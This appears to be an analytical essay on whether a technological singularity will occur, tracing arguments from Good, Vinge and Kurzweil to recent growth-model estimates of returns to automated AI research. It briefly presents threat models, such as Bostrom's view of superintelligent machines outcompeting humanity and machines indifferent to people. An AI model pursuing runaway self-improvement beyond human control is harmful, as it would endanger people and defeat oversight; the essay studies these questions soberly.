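# Whether a technological singularity will ever occur, and the risk of waiting for it

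## What a technological singularity is, and why some call it fantasy, threat or opportunity

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which self-reinforcing technological growth becomes strong enough to break the continuity of human history. Most versions of the idea assume an intelligence explosion, in which machines improve machine intelligence at an accelerating rate until it far exceeds the human level. Some researchers expect this within decades. Others think machines will surpass human intelligence without such an explosion, and a few dismiss the subject as science fiction.

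### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary, and at first it had nothing to do with intelligent machines. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his late friend, a mathematician, about the ever faster progress of technology. This progress seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people could no longer go on living as they had before. Ulam was paraphrasing the conversation, in a passage about whether later generations would still value abstract science.

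The idea of machines that improve machines developed separately. In 1951, Alan Turing thought that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip "our feeble powers" (cited in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline of early arguments). The statistician Irving John Good wrote of an "explosion" in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), and gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He opened the 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

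Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction author, linked the word "singularity" to the creation of superhuman intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he told a NASA symposium that people would have the means to create such intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030 (a window still open in late 2026). He noted that von Neumann had apparently been thinking of ordinary progress. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity because it would put people in the position that animals now occupy towards humans, unable to model what comes next. He thought it could arise through intelligent computers, networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the brain.

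The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass readership. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, described a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly, and he dated it to 2045. The research group AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), reconstructed how he got there:

- All living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ computations per second, on Kurzweil's estimate.
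- By the early 2030s a thousand dollars will buy 10¹⁷ computations per second. With a trillion dollars a year of spending, the world will then add at least one humanity's worth of computing power every year.
- By the mid-2040s a thousand dollars will buy 10²⁶, so the yearly addition will be a billion times the computing power of all human brains. Kurzweil put the singularity here.

Kurzweil kept 2045 in a sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, whose publisher's description has people connecting their brains directly to AI by that year.

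### Good's argument as premises

Kurzweil's date comes from a hardware trend. Good's argument needs no trend at all, and it is short enough to set out in full.

1. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Each of those machines could design a better one in its turn.
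5. So there would be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good stated all of this except the fourth step, which he assumed. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

The argument is conditional. It does not show that anyone will build the first such machine, and its conclusion depends heavily on the fourth step. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) restated it to make both points explicit. He wrote "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. His version has three premises: there will be AI; if there is AI, there will soon be AI+; and if there is AI+,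 there will soon be AI++.

For the first premise, he argued that blind evolution produced human intelligence, so deliberate engineering should be able to produce it too, and faster. For the second, he relied on "extendible methods", which people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children, but almost every program written so far could be improved. The third premise depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thought this thesis was the most promising target for opponents. If a 10 percent gain in one generation yields a 5 percent gain in the next, then 2.5 percent, and so on, the machines keep improving forever but never become more than about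 21 percent better than where they started.

Some readers will object earlier in the argument that "intelligence" is not one measurable thing. Chalmers replied that the argument needs only some capacity that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming ability, and a link between that capacity and something people care about. But if programming ability explodes, other abilities will increase only as far as they depend on it, and Chalmers found the link more plausible for doing science than for being happy.

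### Four claims that people run together

Talk of "the singularity" usually bundles four claims:

1. Human-level AI arrives, that is, AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people.
2. AI surpasses people.
3. AI improves itself at an accelerating rate.
4. Human history breaks as a result.

Someone can accept the first two claims and reject the third. The computer scientist Walsh does this most clearly in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He predicted superhuman AI in thirty or forty years but denied that a runaway would follow, mainly because skill at a task differs from skill at improving one's own skill. He suggested that we might have to program much of that superhuman intelligence "painfully ourselves". His position is coherent, since a chess program can beat every grandmaster alive and contribute nothing to the design of the next chess program. General AI, unlike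 a chess program, could do research, so the third claim becomes more plausible once the second is true, but somebody still has to show that this research would improve AI fast enough to cause a runaway.

The fourth claim can also be accepted or rejected separately from the others. Ulam's sentence asserts a break in history without mentioning AI, while the physicist Eric Chaisson expects both acceleration and superintelligence but denies the break. In his view, as reported in *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), the step need be no more important on a cosmic scale than earlier increases in complexity. The disagreement is partly about scale, since a change that looks ordinary over billions of years could still end every human institution.

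### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

"Accelerating" can describe two different kinds of growth, which Walsh distinguished using two functions of time. The first, 2^t, is exponential and doubles every time *t* rises by one. After a hundred doublings it is about 10³⁰ times its original size, which is still finite. The second, 1/(1 − t), is hyperbolic, and its doubling time keeps shrinking.

| t | 2^t | 1/(1 − t) |
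|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.68 | 4 |
| 0.875 | 1.83 | 8 |
| 0.9375 | 1.92 | 16 |
| 1 | 2 | no finite value |

Each doubling in the right-hand column takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many occur before *t* = 1, where the formula divides by zero. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. The difference comes from the feedback. An exponential quantity grows at a rate proportional to its size, whereas 1/(1 − t) grows at a rate equal to the square of its size.

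Good's loop could produce the second kind. Chalmers quotes a 1996 version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, which assumes that computing speed doubles with every two years of research. If AI systems do the research, their speed doubles after two years, so the next two years' worth of work takes one calendar year, the next takes six months, and the next takes three. The periods 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, and the formula gives unlimited speed within that time.

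No physical process would follow the formula to the end. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, reserved "singularity" for infinite change in finite time and judged that the laws of physics probably forbid it. He used "intelligence explosion" for a rapid rise in intelligence far beyond the human level, which does not require infinite change. Kurzweil also conceded that growth rates would stay finite, but said they would look like a rupture to people without enhanced brains.

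A hyperbolic formula gives a date for the singularity, but an exponential curve has no special point that could mark one. The "knee" that Kurzweil described moves when the vertical axis is rescaled. He therefore had to base his date on a separate threshold, a billion times human computing power. AI Impacts could not see why a profound disruption should wait for that threshold when machines would match all human brains more than a decade earlier.

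It also affects what counts as evidence. Exponential growth predicts a steady doubling time, however short, and would eventually carry machines past people. Doubling times that keep getting shorter would be evidence of a closed feedback loop. Economic history offers some precedent. Hutter cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every fifteen years since the Industrial Revolution. But those are two abrupt steps between long stretches of steady growth, and a third step could likewise settle at a new constant rate.

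Walsh also objected that "intelligence is growing exponentially" means little until someone has fixed the scale for measuring intelligence, because an exponential curve becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Chalmers accepted this and limited his argument to measures that roughly match the intuitive notion of intelligence.

### Fantasy, threat and opportunity

The psychologist Steven Pinker treats the singularity as fantasy. Walsh quotes his 2008 statement in *IEEE Spectrum* that he saw "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity". Pinker noted that the domed cities, jet-pack commuting and nuclear-powered cars imagined in his childhood were easy to picture but never arrived. *Singular Simplicity* (Nordmann, 2008), published in the same magazine that year, attacked the singularity as a dramatic story that reaches its conclusion by extending exponential growth. Pinker's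 examples show that a vivid picture of the future is poor evidence for it, but they do not address Good's premises. His one remark about mechanism is that processing power alone does not solve problems. Vinge had already granted this when he wondered whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever reach a human insight.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who worked at Oxford, sees the singularity as a threat. In a 2002 passage that Walsh quotes, he expected machines and people to be roughly matched only briefly, after which people could no longer compete. By 2014, according to Walsh, he was arguing that this threatens humanity's existence. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, starts from Good's premise and describes an institute set up to prevent such a catastrophe. Eden found that careful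 accounts locate the danger in machines that are indifferent to people, and these writers seldom have in mind the hostile robots seen in films.

Kurzweil saw the singularity mainly as an opportunity. He expected people to merge with their technology, live as long as they wished and escape the limits of their brains, though he added that the same powers would also serve destructive inclinations. He was optimistic partly because he expected people to become the superior minds through this merger, whereas in Bostrom's scenario those minds are separate from people.

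Bostrom and Kurzweil share the premise that intelligence far beyond today's human level will arrive and that the transition to it will be quick. In 1959, Good wrote that the explosion might lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race". Pinker rejects the premise, so he has no reason to choose between these outcomes. A good argument against the explosion therefore removes much of the hope and much of the fear. Some fear would remain, since Walsh, who expects no explosion, still thought that even quite limited AI would have a large effect on war.

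### "Not soon", "not as a runaway" and "never"

Doubters disagree about what they doubt. Some doubt only that the singularity will come soon. Chalmers, who took the idea seriously, said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but gave it a better than even chance before 2100. We can test that forecast by waiting. Walsh doubts that there will be a runaway, and waiting alone can't settle that question because it concerns how fast research will move once machines do it.

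"Never" is much harder to defend than either. If a singularity means infinite intelligence, "never" is probably true but uninteresting, because physical limits rule it out. If it means an intelligence explosion, "never" requires an obstacle that no later discovery removes. Vinge described a world in which single neurons compute far more than most people believed, leaving the hardware of 1992 ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Designers might then fail to keep up with the complexity of their own chips, and progress would level off into a golden age with nothing beyond it. Chalmers listed other possible obstacles: disasters, a lack of desire to build the machines, and deliberate prevention. Any of these might hold for a century, but to support "never" they would have to hold for as long as anyone is capable of trying.

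Whether an intelligence explosion will ever happen is a separate question from how expecting one affects people in the meantime. A speaker in Gizmodo's *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity* complained that people present the singularity as the answer to ill health, climate change and poverty. If that leads anyone to put off work on those problems, the delay does harm now, whether the singularity arrives in 2045 or never.

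## When self-improvement speeds up and when it fades

Chalmers' halving gains and Yudkowsky's ever faster doublings both describe machines that improve machines, and they differ only in how much each improvement adds to the next. Economists have long asked how much each advance in human research adds to the next, and most recent work on the intelligence explosion uses their equation.

### The loop as an equation

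Let *A* stand for the capability of AI systems and *L* for the research effort that goes into improving them. Capability then rises at the speed

dA/dt = k · L^λ · A^(1−β)

where *k* is a constant that fixes the units. The exponent λ (lambda) measures the returns to extra effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually set it below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and some work can't be split up. At λ = 0.5, doubling the researchers speeds up progress by only 41 percent. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, k · L^λ · A^(−β). So if β is 1, the same researchers achieve half the percentage growth once capability has doubled.

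While people do the research, research effort *L* rises only when someone hires more researchers. If AI systems do all of it, *L* rises in proportion to their capability *A*, and the growth rate of *A* becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of *A* then multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there is more research effort, and divides it by 2^β, because the remaining ideas are harder. The outcome depends on the ratio r = λ/β. If r is above 1, growth keeps speeding up and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, growth slows.

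Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, explain the threshold with a simple production process. Suppose 200 units of input yield 20 units of output, and 2 of those go back in as new input, so input grows by 1 percent. When input has reached 400, another 1 percent takes 4 units, so output has to double to 40 for input to keep growing at 1 percent. If output more than doubles, growth speeds up.

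Researchers can estimate r before any loop has closed. Growth stays steady only while L^λ rises as fast as A^β, which means that *A* doubles λ/β times for every doubling of *L*. So r is also the number of times capability doubles when research input doubles, and records of human research contain evidence about it. (Strictly, the input that counts is cumulative, added up over the years, but when effort grows at a steady rate the cumulative total grows at that rate too.)

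### The same first doubling with three different outcomes

Suppose the first doubling after AI takes over the research takes 12 months. In this model, each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

| | 0.8 times as long | Equally long | 1.25 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Fifth doubling | 4.9 months | 12 months | 29 months |
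| Tenth doubling | 1.6 months | 12 months | 89 months |
| First ten together | 4.5 years | 10 years | 33 years |
| After that | infinitely many within 60 months of the start | one a year | slower and slower, with no ceiling |

The 60 months are the sum of 12 + 9.6 + 7.68 + …, which equals 12/(1 − 0.8). If λ is 1, β is about 0.68 in the left-hand column and 1.32 in the right-hand column, so r is roughly 1.5 and 0.76 respectively. A thousandfold gain takes ten doublings, and it arrives almost 29 years later in the right-hand column than in the left. Yudkowsky's example, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last, corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 0, which means he assumed that ideas never get harder to find.

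Progress continues even when r is below 1. In the right-hand column, capability eventually grows roughly as the cube of time, so tripling the time multiplies capability by about 27. Machines on that path could still far surpass people, but their capability would not grow explosively.

### Gains that run into a ceiling

Walsh, like Chalmers, pointed out that endless self-improvement can add up to a bounded total. In his example, each gain is half the last, so if the first gain is no more than 50 percent, the system never exceeds double its original intelligence. He thought most AI systems had behaved somewhat like this, with many easy gains early and great difficulty afterwards. He also cited Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that understanding natural systems more deeply requires ever more specialised knowledge.

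Walsh's sum of halving gains requires a much stronger assumption than an r below 1. No fixed β, however large, produces a ceiling in the growth equation. A ceiling appears only if the difficulty of the next improvement rises without limit as the system approaches a particular level. That is plausible near a physical or mathematical limit, but then the argument depends on where the limit lies, and Walsh saw no reason to place it either close to human intelligence or far above it. He used the halving gains as an illustration and did not measure them.

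In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam, a science fiction writer who also taught at Singularity University, argued that gains might shrink because interesting problems rarely scale linearly. Even the fastest approximate methods for simulating molecules need computing time proportional to the square of the number of particles. Suppose that designing intelligence scales the same way, so that a designer has to be four times as intelligent to produce a design twice as good. An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could then design a successor about 40 percent more intelligent than itself (the square root of 2 is about 1.41). That successor's own design would improve on it by only 19 percent, and later designs would approach a limit of twice the first AI's intelligence.

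The calculation depends on its starting point. The team, at level 1, has already produced an AI at level 2. If the same rule applies to both designers, that AI can produce a machine at 1.41 times 2, and Naam's 40 percent is the consistent answer. Multiplying 1.41 by the team's level instead would put the new machine at about 70 percent of the AI's level, and self-improvement would fail at the first step. That result is inconsistent because it ignores that the team built a machine at twice its own level.

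A larger problem is that Naam's rule leaves out time. Each machine gets one attempt, and the result depends only on its intelligence, so a second year of work would add nothing to the first. In the growth equation, by contrast, research accumulates. If doubling capability takes four times the cumulative research, then r is ½ and, with λ at 1, capability rises in a straight line, with no takeoff and no ceiling. Naam's broader conclusion, that there is no takeoff unless difficulty scales linearly or very nearly so, does match the model, because linear difficulty is the case r = 1.

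He also gave the real example of Intel, which used tens of thousands of people, and probably millions of processor cores, to design better processors, which then ran the software for designing the next ones. The time per doubling stayed roughly constant. This shows that a feedback loop need not run away, but this loop was mostly open, since better chips did not produce more chip designers. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make the same comparison and think AI may differ because it would replace the researchers on a growing share of the work.

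### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

The most thorough philosophical attack on the idea of runaway growth in machine intelligence is *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), by David Thorstad of Vanderbilt University. Thorstad accepts that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, but he disputes the growth that the hypothesis requires. That growth must keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and he thinks few readers appreciate how strong a claim that is. In the model from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Bostrom thought it highly likely that the real transition would take somewhere between minutes and years.

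Thorstad first argues that a claim of this kind starts with a low probability and so needs strong evidence. It isn't enough to show that physics permits such growth, that a few considerations favour it, or even that growth has been accelerating, because fast growth often slows. A famous 1960 model extrapolated the hyperbolic growth of world population and predicted an infinite population by 2026. The United Nations projection that Thorstad cites has the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

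Davidson and colleagues use the same history to argue the other side. By their figures, world population took 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and later doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people produced more ideas about farming, which fed still more people, and r stayed above 1 on average for most of two thousand years. They agree with Thorstad that such acceleration is always part of an S-shaped curve. So the precedent weakens the claim that sustained acceleration is extraordinary, but it supports Thorstad's warning about extrapolating from it. The burden of proof he sets is heaviest for Bostrom's thousandfold rise in a year and a half, and lighter for a burst that fits several years of progress into one.

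Thorstad's main empirical objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the fish near the surface are caught first and the rest are deeper and warier. A billion dollars of inflation-adjusted spending yielded more than forty drugs approved in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991 rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. For semiconductors he relies on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law, the doubling of transistor counts about every two years, survived only because the industry kept adding labour and capital.

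Thorstad concedes that machines would cope better than humans with one cause of the decline, the growing mass of knowledge that each researcher has to master. But another cause is that the easier discoveries get made first, and the ones left would be harder for machines to make too.

Two further objections concern obstacles outside the researcher's mind. A process can go only as fast as its slowest necessary step, and hardware is eventually limited by energy, money and physics.

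Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than quantities such as computing power. A survey he cites found that exponential increases in computing power brought at best linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had kept pace, computers would be 33 million times more intelligent than in 1972, and Thorstad reasonably asks defenders to say what that could mean. But Walsh's complaint that growth claims depend on the scale applies to sceptics too. Thorstad's chess and Go figures are less telling because Elo ratings are already logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies the expected odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in points is exponential growth in the odds.

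Chalmers, one of two philosophers Thorstad answers who had argued for the growth, defended his proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. A fairly small difference in design ability meant that Turing could design a computer while the average person would design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when many easy ideas were still undiscovered. A skeptic can accept that returns were high then and still expect them to fall over many rounds of self-improvement. The example also substitutes design ability for intelligence. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and much worse at designing computers.

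Bostrom defined the speed of progress as "optimization power", the quality-weighted effort going into design, divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. He gave five reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Thorstad accepts three as plausible: engineers could quickly improve the first computer emulation of a brain, an AI could absorb a large library, and better hardware could run more or faster copies. But he sees no reason why any of these gains should be large and lasting enough for an intelligence explosion. The other two reasons, a single brilliant software insight and a sudden shift to general reasoning, seem to him to restate the hope for an explosion without adding evidence.

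Bostrom's model produces hyperbolic growth because he assumed that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence. He supported this with Moore's law, which he read as steady doubling under roughly constant effort. Thorstad answers that the effort rose eighteen-fold, and that growth in transistor counts is not growth in intelligence. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, which in Bostrom's model would make growth slower than exponential.

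### Why falling research productivity does not settle r

Thorstad has good evidence that ideas get harder to find. In the growth equation this means that β is greater than zero, which hardly anyone who uses the equation disputes. But an explosion requires only that β be smaller than λ, so the fall in research productivity has to be compared with how much capability was gained during it.

The chip figures show that a field could sustain an accelerating loop even while its research productivity falls. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 makes about 21 doublings, and an eighteen-fold rise in research effort is a little over 4. Dividing the first by the second gives an r of about 5, far above the threshold, though Thorstad cites the same data as a prime case of decline. Davidson and colleagues also put the recent r for chip technology at about 5 when they count all research inputs. If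 the same rise in effort brought only one doubling in another field, research productivity would fall there too, but r would be about ¼, too low to sustain the loop.

When people do the research, falling productivity means an industry has to find eighteen times as much effort, and eventually it runs out of graduates or money. In a closed loop, the improvements themselves supply the extra effort. Thorstad rightly warns that even a slow decline becomes very large over many cycles, but the research input compounds over the same cycles. He notes that his claim about diminishing productivity does not cover the inputs that machines would supply.

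This also changes the verdict on Bostrom, who defined recalcitrance by the effort needed per unit. Transistor counts rose about three-million-fold over the period while effort rose eighteen-fold, so the effort needed to add one more transistor to a chip fell by a factor of more than 100,000, even though the effort needed for each further doubling rose. Recalcitrance as Bostrom defined it therefore fell, a little more slowly than he assumed. Thorstad's other reply still stands. We can't draw conclusions about AI from a value of r for transistors until somebody shows how much the supply of useful research grows with better chips or software.

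### Forethought's case for a software intelligence explosion

The most detailed attempt to supply that missing step is *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought. It considers a case where the amount of computing hardware stays fixed and AI systems improve only software, meaning algorithms, data, training methods and the programs around a model. New software can be in use within days, whereas a chip factory takes years to build. The evidence is mostly records of how much computing a fixed level of performance requires. For image recognition, the computing needed for training fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. For language models, it halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Forethought compared such rates with the growth in the number of researchers and concluded that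 software had probably been improving faster than research effort grew, which means an r above 1.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, turned this into a simulation. They avoid measuring intelligence directly. Software counts as having doubled when an improvement helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the same AI would. They then built up their estimate of r in steps:

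- They started at 1.4, from an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI. Each doubling of the number of researchers had gone with 1.4 doublings of training efficiency in computer vision.
- They doubled this to 2.8, because more efficient training also allows a developer to train a more capable model.
- They raised it to 4 for improvements made after the main training, such as fine-tuning and better prompting.
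- They cut it to 3 because the computing power available for experiments would no longer grow.
- They cut it to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get new scales of hardware, each with its own easy discoveries.
- They cut it to 1.2 because returns should worsen as software approaches its limits.

They treat anything from 0.4 to 3.6 as possible. The first adjustment matters most, because without it the same chain of corrections ends near 0.6 and the loop fades. They chose a factor of 2 for this adjustment, based on small machine-learning experiments, which suggested 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. Whether the loop speeds up or fades therefore depends on how many extra copies a given gain in capability is equivalent to, and nobody has measured that for AI research.

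An r of 1.2 also produces less acceleration than the word "explosion" suggests. With the paper's middle values for the other parameters, each doubling takes about 3 percent less time than the one before. Most of the speed in its simulation comes from automation itself, which is expected to make software progress 8 times faster immediately (the range is 2 to 32). In the simulation, r declines steadily to zero at the point where software can improve no further, so an r that starts at 1.2 drops below 1 after a sixth of the available doublings.

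Davidson and Houlden give about a 60 percent chance that the process would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. They describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. Their hypothesis could be true even if Thorstad's is false. Three years of progress in one would be a serious shock to institutions, but on Bostrom's curve, intelligence grows more than a thousandfold in about a year and a half.

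### The newest estimates

Later authors have mostly tried to narrow the range of estimates for r. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) provides estimates that others now build on. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects these and other published figures, including a 2024 estimate for computer chess by Erdil and colleagues, alongside Tadepalli's own.

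| Source | Evidence | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | efficiency of AI models, mainly when running | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Four of the five central values lie above 1, but four of the five ranges include 1. The exception is the range for language models, the most relevant field. Chan and colleagues, a group of more than twenty that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, base a calculation on Ho and Whitfill's results. They find that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.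 They call the evidence preliminary, and the condition that nothing else slows progress is demanding. When Ho and Whitfill allowed for the computing power that experiments need, the effective returns fell about threefold, to below 1.

Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, objects to the equation itself. Its standard form implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and Tadepalli finds this implausible. He therefore splits progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, how much research a given amount of computing power yields on those tasks. An explosion needs high returns on both. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit the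 pace of research. Improving capability alone means a fixed stock of computers has to cover more tasks, which leaves less computing power for each.

For capability he finds returns of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, based on how fast the length of tasks AI can complete has grown. The return for efficiency is much lower, at 1.07 in the table. It is the ratio of two growth rates, since efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year while research staff at the leading companies grew about 2.4-fold. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from the published ranges, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of them. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are too noisy and describe past research.

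His more useful result is that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all his other inputs together. None of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress led to an explosion, while 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth did. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

All these figures come from a period when people did most of the research and had more computing power every year. In the equation's loop, AI does the research on fixed hardware. Applying the old r to that loop assumes that λ and β would stay the same when the researchers change. Thorstad's pond makes this plausible for β, but it is much less certain for λ. A million copies of one model might duplicate each other's work far more than a million people would, or they might coordinate far better.

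A low r for software would not be enough to support "never". Davidson and colleagues argue that the returns from different feedback loops add up, since AI could also design better chips and, with robots, build the factories that make them. A software loop with an r of 0.8 would fade on its own, but together with a chip loop at 0.5 it would reach 1.3 and accelerate, though more slowly because factories take time. In a research note they describe as rough, they put the chance of acceleration at about 50 percent for software alone, 75 percent with chip design added and 90 percent with chip production as well, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles. Someone who claims "never" has to show that the sum stays below 1, or that some necessary part of the work, such as running experiments, won't go faster however much research effort the machines supply.

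## What greater intelligence might not be able to speed up

Experiments may not be the only obstacle to faster research, however capable machines become. Walsh (2016) collected many others that critics of the singularity have proposed. Besides diminishing returns, he gave five arguments about what extra intelligence can and can't achieve. The computer scientist Yampolskiy answered all of them in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), although he had made nearly the same arguments himself two years earlier. He still leaned towards expecting a singularity.

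### Walsh's arguments and Yampolskiy's replies

Walsh thinks that a dog whose mind ran faster, an example he takes from Vinge, would probably still never play chess. He adds that human intelligence also depends on many years of experience and training, which a higher clock speed may not replace. Yampolskiy answers that nobody has run the experiment. He notes that animals have learned some sign language and simple arithmetic, and that some people missing most of their brain have near-normal abilities. He also argues that an Intel 286, a processor from the early 1980s, could recognise live speech if it ran fast enough.

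The processor example supports Walsh's argument more than Yampolskiy's. A faster 286 can run a speech-recognition program, but somebody has to write the program first. So Walsh is right that speed alone isn't enough. But Good's argument starts with a machine that can already do a researcher's work, and making a researcher think a hundred times faster would matter far more than doing the same for a dog. These machines also wouldn't each need years of training, because software can be copied.

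Walsh also objects to treating human intelligence as a tipping point. Human intelligence is one part of a spectrum that runs from cockroach through mouse to human, and accounts of the singularity rarely specify whether a machine has to surpass the average person or the most intelligent one who ever lived. Some proponents reply that people are special because only they can design new intelligence. Walsh finds this circular, since it assumes that people are intelligent enough to build the machine that starts the runaway growth in intelligence.

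Yampolskiy defends the threshold with the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a person following rules with unlimited time and paper can compute exactly what a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer, can compute. But the thesis concerns only what is computable in principle, and an ordinary laptop with enough memory already meets that standard without improving itself. The level at which machines can take over AI research from people is a more modest threshold and easier to defend. Walsh allows that some tipping point may exist. His argument counts against a runaway beginning as soon as a machine matches the average person, but it doesn't rule out one beginning later.

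Walsh thinks one of the strongest arguments against a singularity is that being good at a task is different from being good at improving oneself. A system that learns to recognise speech doesn't also learn to design better learning algorithms. People, too, find it much easier to improve at a particular task than at learning in general, and raw IQ scores have risen only slowly over the past century. Walsh wrote in 2016 that deep learning algorithms "have not improved themselves", because human designers had worked out every advance up to then.

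That remark is now out of date. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent built on language models, which found algorithms that cut the training time of language models by 1 percent. This is very far from runaway improvement, but AlphaEvolve did improve the training of the kind of system it is built on. The comparison with people is also weak, since nobody can copy a brain or edit its design.

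Yampolskiy replies that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at AI research. That is true by definition, but it doesn't establish how much improvement is possible, and he concedes that this is probably Walsh's strongest objection. Walsh's evidence for his distinction is dated, but the distinction still holds, because machines that are good at research would make slow progress if r were low.

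Yampolskiy also answers Walsh's argument about halving gains with the series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, whose terms keep shrinking while the total grows without limit. The total grows so slowly that it takes 12,367 terms to pass 10. A machine that improved in this way would have no upper limit on its intelligence, but its progress would be too slow to count as an intelligence explosion.

Walsh's argument from limits starts with physics, where nothing can travel faster than light. He thinks that other limits may emerge from complexity itself. His example is Dunbar's number, a limit of between 100 and 250 stable relationships in human social groups, based on a correlation between brain size and group size in primates. Yampolskiy agrees that limits exist, and adds that some tasks have a best possible solution. Computers have solved checkers, for instance, so greater intelligence couldn't play it any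 better. But he thinks the limits on intelligence may be so distant that we would never see an intelligence explosion approach them. Walsh also expects the physical limits on electronic machines to be much higher than those on brains. Like his argument from halving gains, this one depends on where the limits lie, so it doesn't rule out an explosion by itself.

Computational complexity imposes mathematical limits. For some problems, the work grows so quickly with the size of the problem that faster machines hardly help. If each extra item doubles the work, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more items in the same time, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Other problems are undecidable, which means no program can solve every case, however fast it runs.

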